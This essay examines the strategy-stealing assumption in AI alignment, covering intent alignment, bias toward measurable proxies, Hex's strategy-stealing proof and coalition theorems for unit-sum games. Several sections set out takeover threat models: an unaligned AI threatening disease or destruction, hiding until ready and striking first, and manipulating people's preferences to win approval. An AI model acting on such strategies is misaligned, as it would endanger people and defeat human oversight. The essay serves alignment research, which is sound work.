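# The strategy-stealing assumption and whether aligned AI serves long-term goals as well as short-term ones

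## What the assumption says and which goals are in question

The strategy-stealing assumption is that once advanced artificial intelligence exists, people with AI systems on their side can gain influence over the long-run future as quickly as AI systems that have other goals, even before those people decide what they want that future to contain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, set it out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Alignment, loosely, is the work of getting an AI to act on people's behalf. Researchers still disagree about whether the assumption is true, and in particular whether it holds for everything people want or mainly for things they can measure quickly.

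Christiano supposes that unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the other 99%, and asks whether humans can expect to direct 99% of the future. That depends on how well each side converts resources such as money, computers or land into further influence. If the AI is much better at this, its share grows and the human share shrinks, however large the human lead at the start. If every 1% in human hands is as productive as the AI's 1%, the shares should hold steady on average. A theorem about coalitions makes this step precise. The same reasoning applies to other starting ratios, so humans who begin with half of the resources could hope to direct half the future.

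This reasoning depends on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. "Similarly sized" refers to the resources a group holds, so a handful of rich people might count as a large group. "Stealing" is a game theory term for using a strategy that was open to one's opponent, so it doesn't require spying on the AI or copying its moves.

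Flexible influence means resources, knowledge, security and position whose use the holder can decide later. Flexibility matters because humans and the AI want different things. Take an AI that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a goal no human shares. Its best plan probably starts with buying land, building power stations, doing science and defending itself, and turns to making paperclips only much later. The earlier steps would serve almost any purpose, so humans can follow the same plan up to that point and then choose what to do with what they have gained. Copying the plan works less well if the AI gets ahead by investing early in machinery that can make only paperclips. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore assumes that good plans for one fixed goal mostly involve acquiring things that are useful for many goals.

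If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, an aligned AI can compete without first working out what humans ultimately want. It needs to match the unaligned AI at gaining influence and keep that influence in human hands, and it can leave the question of what a good future would be for later. This removes what looks like a serious disadvantage, since an unaligned AI can plan for its one goal from the first day, while people disagree about what future they want and mostly have not thought about it very hard.

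In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano described the assumption as a premise in an argument that a particular AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought it worked more like a goal, since researchers were choosing their problems in order to make it true. That goal makes sense only if the assumption is reasonably easy to make true and flexible influence is enough to get people most of what they really want, which it might not be if delay is itself harmful. If either condition fails, Wei Dai argued, it would be better to work on something else, such as getting governments to stop unaligned AI from arising at all. Wei Dai also noticed that people, including Christiano, switched between the claim about influence and a stronger claim that the outcome would be good. Christiano's written version covers only influence, so it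 would hold even if humans kept their 99% and then wasted it all.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

In economics, a principal is a person on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Writers on AI have borrowed both words. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses them to define misalignment, which arises when the AI has the wrong objectives or when the AI and its principals have different information. A principal can be a group, and one AI can have several principals. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users as principals.

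An unaligned AI pursues goals its principals do not share. Christiano calls the opposite case intent alignment, which *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines as the AI trying to do what its principal wants it to do. An AI can meet this definition and still make mistakes. Suppose it goes out to buy apples because it believes its principal likes them, when the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to do what the principal wants and was only wrong about what that was. An aligned AI can also misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano writes that more knowledge would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

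This definition is deliberately narrow and does not require an assistant to be equally skilled at helping with all of its principal's goals. An assistant could be superb at raising its principal's income and nearly useless at helping the principal bring up a happy child. If it tries equally hard at both, it is still fully intent-aligned.

"What the principal wants" is the less precise half of the definition, and Christiano acknowledged that it is "even more problematic than 'trying.'" People can want things now that undermine what they want later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a farmer who eats the whole grain store during a famine and is then unable to plant. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI that acts as a delegate, doing what people say, from one that acts as a trustee, serving their best interest even against their short-term preferences.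 A delegate would help the farmer eat the grain, while a trustee might refuse and would then need to explain where its authority to refuse comes from.

Christiano leans towards the trustee. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano said that "preferences" there usually meant preferences-on-reflection, roughly what a person would prefer after thinking well and with good information, rather than what they say when asked. This matters because a user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, and an AI that relied on the user's stated view could not protect that control. There may be no fact about what someone would want after ideal reflection, and Christiano granted that a given process of reflection might fail to capture a person's actual preferences. But fitting an AI to a snapshot of preferences also has problems. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), such an AI may misrepresent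 a person's longer-term commitments, and if it also shapes those preferences, it can earn approval by changing what people ask for. Judging alignment by results does not help either. A harmful outcome does not prove that the AI was misaligned, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, and anyone who judges by consequences still has to say how far ahead to look.

### Getting what can be measured

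Christiano also wrote the best-known account of how AI might favour some goals over others, in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever will sway him. Both techniques are powerful, and both depend on quick, easily measured results. Trial and error cannot help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no trial reveals the answer. The helper has to understand what Bob would consider a good society and why a given vote would help create it. Data is still useful, but only if the helper already knows how to interpret it.

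Christiano gives five such pairs, with the measurable goal first:

- persuading someone, and helping them figure out what is true;
- reducing their feeling of uncertainty, and increasing their knowledge;
- improving the life satisfaction they report, and helping them live a good life;
- reducing reported crimes, and preventing crime;
- increasing their wealth on paper, and increasing their effective control over resources.

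The first goal in each pair was already easier to pursue long before computers existed. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal whose results can be measured. So people optimize measurable proxies for what they want, and the proxies work for a while. Profit tracks value to customers until the easiest way to raise it is to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces reduce complaints at first by solving crimes and later by suppressing complaints. Investors try to use their profits to affect the world and end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded.

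People notice the early failures and repair them by improving the proxy or banning the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complicated, the repair work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs trial and error with its own measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the human position to that of someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing much happens and nobody can say who is accountable.

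*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the scenario depends on easy-to-measure goals having a much larger advantage in machine learning than they already have among people and their institutions. Otherwise, the scenario describes familiar problems with targets and league tables, which societies have survived. The critic doubts that the scenario is probable enough to worry about and offers three objections, but doesn't call any of them decisive. Christiano asserts that the advantage is much larger in machine learning and gives a plausible mechanism, but his essay contains no measurements.

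Christiano presents the story as one of the most important problems people would face if they *fail* to solve intent alignment, so it cannot show by itself that intent-aligned AI would have the same defect. But the lopsidedness comes from training by trial and error, which makes a system good at whatever gives a measurable result, regardless of its motives. Even if a developer somehow gave an AI trained this way exactly the right intentions, it might still be much better at raising reported life satisfaction than at improving people's lives.

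The last pair on the list bears directly on strategy-stealing. Flexible influence is a form of effective control over resources, so it belongs on the hard-to-measure side. In discussing the assumption, Christiano said the right sort of request to an AI is "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits. An AI can check the first half against a bank balance. The investors with the flattering advisers went wrong on the second half. An AI that only helped with measurable things could leave its principals with 99% of the world's wealth on paper but a much smaller share of the influence over its future.

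### Distant, hard to specify, slow to verify

"A bias towards short-term goals" is too broad a description of all this. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, riceissa found the term "short-term preferences" confusing and listed six ways in which a preference can be short or long. They include its time horizon, how much reflection it is based on, and whether a human can understand the reasoning for an action or only evaluate it by some procedure. Christiano replied that he meant "short" in only two of the six senses: the time horizon, and whether the AI assesses its next action or pursues an open-ended goal.

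To assess whether AI serves some goals better than others, we need to separate three properties. A goal can be distant in time, so that success depends on what happens years from now. It can be hard to specify, meaning that its holder cannot yet state it precisely enough to instruct or train an AI. And it can be slow to verify, meaning that reliable evidence of success arrives long after the action. Goals for the long-term future often have all three properties, which is presumably why people use "long-term" to cover all of them, but many other goals have only one or two.

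| Goal | Distant in time | Hard to specify | Slow to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a difficult theorem | Often | No | No |
| Keeping nuclear waste sealed for ten thousand years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treating a friend kindly today | No | Yes | No |
| Judging correctly by tomorrow what a rival government intends | No | No | Often |
| Creating a society its members would endorse on reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

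An AI can get feedback on some distant goals. A proof may take years of work, but a competent reader or a computer program can check the finished argument quickly, and can check many of the intermediate steps as they appear. The waste repository is easier to specify than people usually expect of a long-term goal, since an engineer can write the requirement on a single page, but no one alive will see whether the design met it. Kindness to a friend is over by the evening, and the friend's reaction gives a fair idea of how it went, but few people could write down what kindness requires in terms that also cover the next friend and the next occasion. The intelligence estimate is due tomorrow and has a definite answer, but that answer may sit in a closed archive for thirty years.

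Sorted this way, Christiano's five pairs have little to do with how far in the future a goal lies. Living a good life is hard to specify. Preventing crime is fairly easy to specify, but a police force can distort the figures that arrive quickly, and better evidence takes longer. Someone may need help figuring out what is true for a decision they must make this week. An AI could therefore fail people badly in the short term, and could also be excellent at some projects that take a century.

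The properties also call for different remedies. If a goal is hard to specify, its holder might gather flexible influence now and specify the goal later, which is the strategy-stealing approach. Waiting doesn't help someone who must choose a repository design this year and needs a way to judge the plan before the results come in. A goal that is merely distant may need only patience from the AI and the people who direct it.

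Present training methods give some reason to take the worry seriously. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers steer current systems largely by conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons of answers and other signs of immediate satisfaction. In doing so, developers assume that an answer people like now will also do them good in later years. An AI that learned to want approval would simply be misaligned. The harder case is an AI that has the right intentions but is not value-neutral, meaning that its uneven abilities keep it from serving every goal in a given set about equally well. Such an AI could do its honest best for everyone and still give people with measurable goals an advantage over people without them, and favor a single person's measurable wants over that person's other wants.

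## The symmetry argument and what it proves

"Strategy-stealing" comes from combinatorial game theory, the study of finite games such as chess in which two players take turns and hide nothing from each other. The standard example is Hex, in which Red and Blue take turns colouring cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons with the same number of cells along each side. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. When the board is full, exactly one player has connected their edges, so the game cannot end in a draw.

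The mathematician John Nash proved that whoever moves first in Hex can always win. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, give a short version of the proof, which runs as follows:

1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy, meaning a set of replies that wins whatever the opponent does.
2. Suppose the second player has it.
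3. The first player colours any cell, ignores it from then on, and pretends to be the second player. The first player then follows the supposed winning strategy, reflected across the board so that it connects the right pair of edges.
4. If the strategy ever calls for the ignored cell, the first player already owns it, and so colours some other cell and ignores that one instead.
5. An extra cell of your own colour never hurts you in Hex, so the first player wins.
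6. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy after all, and the first player must have one.

The proof needs two conditions. The game must be symmetric, so that either player can use the other's strategy with the same result, and an extra move must never be a disadvantage. Chess fails the second condition because it has positions where a player would rather pass than move. Modern Go fails the first because the second player gets extra points to compensate for moving second. Tic-tac-toe meets both, but it allows draws, so the argument shows only that the second player cannot force a win.

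Nash's proof doesn't show where the first player should play. It covers Hex boards of every size, but by 2016 computer searches had completely solved only boards of up to nine cells a side, and the standard board has eleven. A made-up game shows how hard it can be to find a winning strategy that is known to exist. The first player begins by choosing which side to play in a difficult game that cannot end in a draw. They can win because one of the sides has a winning strategy, but they have to solve the original game to know which side to choose.

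Bodwin and Grossman asked whether the gap also exists in more natural games. They studied a class of games, including Hex, in which players take turns claiming items and the first to complete a winning set wins. They took Hex positions whose winner is hard to determine and built a larger symmetric game from each, using two copies of the board and two extra tokens. Anyone who could find a winning first move in the larger game would also know who wins the original position. Finding a winning move is therefore PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Few computer scientists expect such problems to have a fast general solution. Some games in the class are easy, including one in which every opening move is equally good, so the result is about the class as a whole rather than every game in it. It still shows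 that you can know a winning strategy exists and have no practical way to find it.

### A theorem about shares

Hex has two players and one winner, whereas many parties compete for influence over the future at once and may end up sharing it. The claim that humans with 99% of the resources can expect 99% of the future therefore rests on a different theorem, which the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

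In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action from the same list and then receives a non-negative share of a fixed total. The shares add up to 1, and they can depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, x, which the players may not know.

Taylor's previous post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*, has an example of such a fact. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. An AI has to buy solar panels for a user who has no opinion. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, the AI can spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. A user with a tenth of the world's panels will then generate a tenth of the world's solar energy whichever colour the sun turns, so the AI can protect the user's relative position without predicting the colour.

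A unit-sum game is symmetric if shares depend on what players do and not on who they are. More exactly, if the players swap places in any way and take their actions with them, their shares must move with them too. The formula in Taylor's post is slightly wrong. If player 1 moves to player 2's place, that place should receive player 1's action, but in the formula it can receive player 3's. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same mistake in a well-known economics paper from 1986 and showed that, with three or more players, the incorrect condition forces everyone's payoffs to be equal. In a unit-sum game, every player would then get 1/n whatever anyone did. The mistake doesn't affect Taylor's proof, which works with the correct condition.

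A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. Taylor's second theorem applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other coalitions' policies, this coalition has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever x turns out to be.

Suppose the players outside the large coalition form one group of size m. They make up at most 1/k of all players, so the coalition has room for k − 1 separate teams of m members, perhaps with some people left over. Each team chooses its actions at random in exactly the way the outsiders do, but independently of them and of the other teams. Counting the outsiders, there are now k groups behaving identically, and in a symmetric game they must all expect the same share. Together they cannot have more than the whole, so the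 outsiders can expect at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest. The people left over can do whatever they like, since anything they win also belongs to the coalition.

In the 99-to-1 case, k is 100. A hundred players have equal resources, and an unaligned AI controls one of them. Each of the 99 human players is a team of one. If the AI puts its money into power stations with probability 70% and into mines with probability 30%, each human player chooses independently with the same probabilities. Each of the hundred players expects 1% of the total, so the humans together expect 99%.

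The humans need very little coordination for this. If there were a thousand players and the AI controlled ten, the humans would form 99 teams of ten, and each team would need only as much internal coordination as the AI's ten players have. The teams would not have to talk to each other. But the 99% is an average over possible outcomes. The theorem also holds if one of the hundred players ends up with everything and each is equally likely to be that player. Humans would then have a 99% chance of holding the whole future and a 1% chance of holding none of it.

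The theorem guarantees nothing to a group with less than half of the players. Taylor's first theorem shows why with a game in which everyone names a number and the players who named the most popular one split the prize. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Outsiders can only guess that number, so if there are enough numbers to choose from, they can expect to win almost nothing. So humans can use the symmetry argument only while they and their aligned AI systems hold most of the resources. If unaligned AI held most of them, it could use the argument instead.

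### Five players and two colours

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found that a majority in a symmetric game cannot always expect at least its proportional share. A commenter called cousin_it then proposed a simpler example, in which five players each choose red or blue. Every member of the larger group pays a dollar to every member of the smaller group, and if all five choose the same colour, nobody pays anything.

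If the players divide four to one, each of the four loses $1 and the fifth player gains $4. If they divide three to two, each of the three loses $2 and each of the two gains $3. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 10 turns the payoffs into shares. In a four-to-one division, the larger group gets 10% each and the single player gets 60%. In a three-to-two division, the larger group gets nothing and the other two get 50% each. If everyone chooses the same colour, they all get 20%. The shares always add up to 100%, so this is a symmetric unit-sum game.

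Now suppose two players are allies and always choose different colours, one red and one blue. The other three players form a coalition and have four possible combinations:

| Choices of the other three | Red–blue division | Allies' total share | Other three's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three red | 4–1 | 70% | 30% |
| Two red, one blue | 3–2 | 50% | 50% |
| One red, two blue | 2–3 | 50% | 50% |
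| Three blue | 1–4 | 70% | 30% |

The three are 60% of the players but can never get more than 50% of the total, even if they know what the allies will do. Choosing at random doesn't help, since an average of these results cannot be higher than the best of them. Taylor's theorem guarantees them 50%, because 60% of the players is enough for k = 2 but less than the two thirds needed for k = 3. The example therefore shows that no theorem could guarantee more to a coalition of this size.

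The three players in the majority do best by copying the allies, but they still lose as a group because three players don't divide evenly into pairs. Two of them choose different colours and do exactly as well as the allied pair. The third has no partner, so whichever colour they choose, they end up in the larger group and get nothing.

This problem shrinks as the majority grows. A coalition with 98.9% of the players is guaranteed 89/90 of the total, or about 98.89%. In the case Christiano started with, 99 humans face a single AI player, and nobody is left over. The colour game is therefore a poor reason to doubt that humans with 99% of the resources would keep 99% of the influence. The problem matters more if humans have a modest majority. With 65% of the players, they could count on only half of the total, even if every condition of the theorem held.

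### What the theorem needs

The symmetry condition already contains most of the strategy-stealing assumption. If an action gives the same result to anyone who takes it, then whatever works for an AI will also work for a human group of the same size. The theorem assumes this and derives proportional shares from it. It does not show that human groups have the same options as an unaligned AI, which is what people disagree about. If alignment made an AI slower or less capable, for example, its users would have fewer options.

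The humans in the proof also know the AI's policy, since their teams have to choose actions the same way it does. They wouldn't need to know it if the AI's choice were the only thing they were uncertain about. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-sided games with a fixed total, would then give them one random mixture of actions that secured the same share whatever the AI did. But the AI may also know something about the world that humans don't. For example, an AI that had worked out that the sun was going to turn green would buy only green panels. Humans could do the same if they learned of its plan in time. Otherwise they would have to guess, and those who bought blue panels would fall behind.

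Taylor also raised the difficulty that the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have. A company on the coast might gain by building a harbour, but a company in the mountains that copied it would waste its money. Taylor suggested treating an action as a rule for turning circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The mountain company would then copy a rule such as "build whatever transport suits your location" and might build a railway. But Taylor saw no obvious way to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour and left the question for further work. Someone watching the coastal company sees only a harbour, which many different rules could have produced.

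The theorem also assumes that players can win or lose shares of a total but can't change its size. Wars can destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over, so the theorem doesn't cover threats or first strikes.

Finally, the theorem assumes that a share is equally valuable to whoever holds it. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals* points out that some kinds of power are more useful for some values than for others. A user who cares mainly about futures with a green sun wants green solar panels, and a mix of 60% green and 40% blue suits only someone who hasn't decided. The post suggests that an aligned AI could estimate which kinds of power a "benchmark" unaligned AI would acquire and then acquire the same kinds for its user. The aligned AI could also copy how the benchmark AI weighs early gains against later ones. Copying the benchmark keeps the user competitive but leaves them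 with a mix of resources chosen to suit someone else's goals, and the theorem doesn't establish how flexible that mix is.

In a 2021 essay, Hu argued that the theorems give Christiano's model rather weak support. In Hu's view, the original idea from game theory almost never applies directly to AI, because AI scenarios are not two-player games with alternating turns. Hu added that Taylor's first theorem covers only a very specific kind of game, and that the second requires a coalition of a certain size with advance knowledge of the other players' strategies. The size requirement is not a problem if humans have 99% of the resources. The need for advance knowledge and the assumption of symmetry are more serious problems. Hu still thought the framework was useful for organizing intuitions about competition, partly because many contests depend mainly on a single resource that everyone already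 knows how to gather.

### Finding a strategy as good as the AI's

Christiano argues more from examples than from the theorem. Humans today have different preferences and different amounts of influence, and Christiano expects the long-run future to depend on which preferences carry the most weight and which futures are physically possible. People can do little to change what is physically possible. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions might change the date by only decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years. Barring extinction, people can influence the long-run future mostly by changing how much weight different preferences carry.

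Much of that weight comes from controlling resources, and Christiano thinks strategy-stealing works best there. If an unaligned AI has a good plan for making money, an aligned AI can follow it and put the money into a different bank account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values, but this works equally well for others only if their values are at least as common, so a minority cannot match a majority this way. Christiano also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values. The other side might have no matching manoeuvre and might need to set up a different parliament. Christiano concedes that "there isn't a clean argument for strategy-stealing" and proposes the assumption as a plausible default whose failures researchers should look for.

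To match an unaligned AI's strategy, the aligned AI in Christiano's argument "uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy". If the unaligned AI made its plan by studying markets and simulating the results of different investments, the aligned AI would study the same markets and run similar simulations. It would not need to know that the other AI existed. Nor would it need to copy the other AI's actions, which would often fail. In Go, a player who answers every move with its mirror image is always one move behind, and a good opponent can exploit this.

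This helps with Taylor's problem about circumstances. An AI that runs the planning procedure for itself starts from its own situation, so a mountain company's AI would have no reason to propose a harbour. This also partly closes the gap between knowing that a strategy exists and finding it. Nash's proof gives no method for finding one, whereas an unaligned AI that has found a good plan must have used a working method. But the aligned AI has to be able to run that method equally well, and being intent-aligned doesn't make it a good planner.

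Wei Dai objected that the two AI systems could not literally use the same procedure, because only the unaligned AI has a fixed long-term goal to plan for. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would search for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals, and that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least this well. This is a slightly different problem from the one the unaligned AI solves, and the strategy-stealing assumption is supposed to bridge the difference.

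Wei Dai also asked what would happen if users failed to see that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that a user who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to do what the others were doing. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. You might know that your opponent is getting better positions without knowing what to play, and the only remedy is to hand over every move to a chess program of your own. That works in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the game is soon over. But someone who hands over the pursuit of influence to an AI may have to judge a plan many years before it produces results.

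## Strategies a majority cannot copy

Suppose humans could judge every plan correctly and had aligned AI systems that planned as well as any unaligned AI. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources might still have options that the holders of the other 99% lacked. Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and considers failure to align AI the most important. Several of the others would remain even with perfect alignment, because the two sides differ in what they need to survive, how much they mind destruction and how easily they can agree among themselves. The list also includes influence over simulated civilizations, which might change the best strategies but doesn't clearly favour either side.

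### People are easier to threaten than machines

An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to spread a disease or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Humans can't make the same threat in return, because the AI doesn't eat or fall ill. It does need electricity and chips, and Christiano notes that its dependence on complex infrastructure might be the greater weakness. But an aligned AI needs the same infrastructure and also has to keep its principals alive.

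The strategy-stealing plan puts off choosing goals, so someone has to survive to choose them later. The goal "do what this human wants" is short to describe only while the AI can consult the human. If the human dies, the AI has to reconstruct their wishes from whatever records it has. A goal of making paperclips fits in one sentence and doesn't depend on anyone's survival. An opponent could exploit this difference by killing the human or by manipulating what they want.

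Christiano thinks that putting some people in cold storage and reviving them later would be a workable remedy even in the extreme case. Most people would be very unhappy with a world that required this, but Christiano thinks it will almost certainly not be necessary. Milder precautions, such as living in sealed shelters, would also be a heavy burden on people. The paperclip AI has no such burden, so it can put more of its resources into the contest.

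### Threats to destroy everything

Christiano also imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't copy this, because they would be risking the 99% they already expect in order to gain the last 1%.

If the X-agents give in, they keep 50%. If they refuse, and the Y-agents carry out the threat with probability *p*, they can expect 99% × (1 − *p*), so refusing is better as long as *p* is below about 49%. The Y-agents therefore have to convince them that destruction is roughly as likely as not, even though the Y-agents would also lose their own 1%. They might manage this if they had no use for 1%, or if they could bind themselves in advance to carry out the threat. The X-agents could bind themselves never to give in, which would deter anyone who makes threats only to gain from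 them. But if both sides have bound themselves, the world ends. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being "a big deal."

A critic of the assumption devised a small game in which a cautious player loses despite having the same moves as the opponent. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and an outcome with no winner at 0. They differ only in how much they value the other's victory, which is worth 2 to A and 0 to B.

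A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise nobody wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The way to solve the game is to start with B's turn:

1. For B, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press.
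2. If A passes, then, A can expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, A gets 2 for certain.

A would therefore rather lose than risk a world with no winner, so it surrenders and B wins without pressing the button. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B did about A's, A would have pressed and won 60% of the time. Better negotiation wouldn't have helped A, since the players already avoid any destruction.

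This game breaks the theorem's condition that the players are dividing a fixed total. But a total that can shrink doesn't always help the less cautious side. Suppose two players each own half of a galaxy and burn resources in a race for a second galaxy, which they then divide in proportion to what each has burned. Each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy. They divide the second galaxy equally and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each. Copying works perfectly here, in that neither player falls behind, but together they have wasted half a galaxy. (A real race might waste much less, if a tiny fraction of the available energy is enough to send probes at almost the speed of light.)

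### Taking risks with everyone's future

Some agents may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive technologies that more cautious agents avoid. Even a group that does care may take too much risk if it is small. For example, a technology might double such a group's share of the world's resources, from 1% to 2%, but have a 1% chance of destroying everything. The group's expected share would rise to 1.98%, so the gamble would look well worth taking. A united majority with 99% could gain at most one percentage point, which a 1% risk of losing everything would cancel out.

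The majority could instead split into 99 groups and let each take the same gamble. If the unaligned AI took it too, the world would face a hundred separate risks and have about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Nobody would gain anything, because doubling everyone's resources leaves everyone's share the same.

Christiano isn't very worried about recklessness because he thinks extinction would be much easier to cause deliberately than by taking risks. This is a reason to worry less about recklessness than about deliberate destruction, but it isn't very reassuring. Wei Dai replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and said this problem may deserve its own place on the list.

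### Easier agreement among agents with explicit goals

The symmetry argument assumes that each human team can coordinate as effectively as the AI's forces do, which may be unrealistic. Suppose ten unaligned AI systems have goals they can write down. They can pool their factories under one manager, instruct it to make paperclips and staples in a fixed ratio, and then leave it alone. Ten people who don't yet know what they want can't write such instructions. They need a board, voting rules and a way to dismiss the manager, and they have to trust one another not to misuse what the factories earn.

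If large coalitions are much more productive than small ones, the AI systems could form one with 1% of the world's resources and outgrow the humans, who couldn't form 99 like it. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because the advantage can't exceed the gain from working in a big coalition, and people who want flexible influence have reasonable ways to share it. They could divide the proceeds equally and argue later about how to use them, or hold a lottery for control. These arrangements work best among people who already trust each other. One commenter on the essay was less confident that coordination would be easy and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard.

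### Striking first

Another reader objected that if eliminating the opponent is a workable strategy, copying it afterwards is useless. In the reader's example, a slow gunfighter plans to copy a fast one's strategy, which is to shoot first, but is shot before finding out what it is. Someone pointed out that the slow gunfighter never had half of the power. The objector then made the two equally fast, but the one who waits to see what the other does still dies.

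The standard reply, which is logically correct, is that the argument requires only that both sides have equally good strategies available, not that one side wait and copy the other. Both gunfighters can decide to shoot first before either has drawn.

Striking first helps humans less than it helps a gunfighter. A gunfighter knows who the opponent is, but an unaligned AI might hide until it was ready, and humans can't strike first at something they don't know exists. Humans also don't want to kill one another. Suppose there were a hundred equal players, 99 humans and one AI, and any of them could wipe out all the others by moving first. By the symmetry theorem, the winner would have a 99% chance of being human, but only if every human was willing to kill everyone else. If only the AI was willing, its chance of winning would be far higher than 1%.

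How much this matters depends on whether attack is easier than defence. The objector thought attack was so much easier with current technology that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win, but gave no calculation. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that defensive AI, unlike hostile AI, has to obey the law, and argues that an attacker who wins decisively in one area could break the whole defence. It recommends several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses, and concludes that the balance remains uncertain even if alignment is solved.

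Attack and defence can also require different skills. The developers of a secure operating system might prove mathematically that their code has no flaws of certain kinds, while an attacker has to find only one flaw that the proof doesn't cover. The developers can't learn how to secure the system just from knowing the attacker's strategy.

### The dispute over the verdict

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation for thinking about AI alignment. Part of the reason is that a majority can often stop a minority without copying it. People with 99% of the world's resources could inspect data centres, outlaw dangerous projects, and coordinate to shut down any unaligned AI they found. Copying the AI's strategy should let them keep their 99%, and these other options might well let them keep more.

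Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the essay for a collection of the best 2019 posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, he called it even-handed and well reasoned, but it persuaded him of the opposite conclusion, that the assumption is mostly false. He expected an unaligned force to "punch above its weight" even under nearly ideal conditions, and after the events of 2020 he doubted that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

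Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, went further in a comment on Hu's essay. He accepted that humans would keep their share *if* the assumption held. He liked the details of Christiano's essay, but would have concluded it by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and a waste of time. He argued that unaligned AI could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that would harm humans much more than they harmed the AI. Humans, meanwhile, would bicker, observe laws and taboos, and lack a coherent idea of what they were trying to do. Safety measures, such as acting cautiously or waiting for human approval, might also make their aligned AI systems less capable.

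Some of this disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. One reader thought that humans would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they started with 99%, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But this reader was a little confused about how humans would get into that position, and usually worried about scenarios in which people failed to solve alignment and deployed unaligned AI anyway, so the AI ended up with most of the resources. Byrnes also pictures a different situation, in which humans bicker among themselves.

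But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone imagined the same situation. An approximation is usually good enough if its errors are small, but the errors here could be enormous. A successful threat might take half of the future from the majority, and a successful first strike all of it. So Christiano's verdict is reasonable only if such events are unlikely. To stop them without copying them, people would have to find the hostile AI in time and act together, which secrecy and poor coordination would prevent. None of the three estimates how likely that is. The list of failures is still useful for deciding what to defend against, and several people who use the assumption say they use it this way, to ask why it might fail in a particular case and by how much.

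### If AI served every goal equally well

Even if developers built a completely value-neutral AI, which helped equally with every goal, people would still need food and air, so an opponent could threaten them. Agents who didn't mind destruction could still make threats and take risks that others wouldn't, and a hidden attacker could strike first. Better AI might make it easier to defend against all of these, but it would also help the attackers.

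These problems have little to do with whether a goal is short-term or long-term. A parent who wants a child to be safe this winter is as vulnerable to a plague as someone planning for the next million years. The paperclip AI that threatens them both may have longer-term goals than either of them. If humans lost influence in this way, that would not be evidence that their own AI had favoured their short-term goals over their long-term ones.

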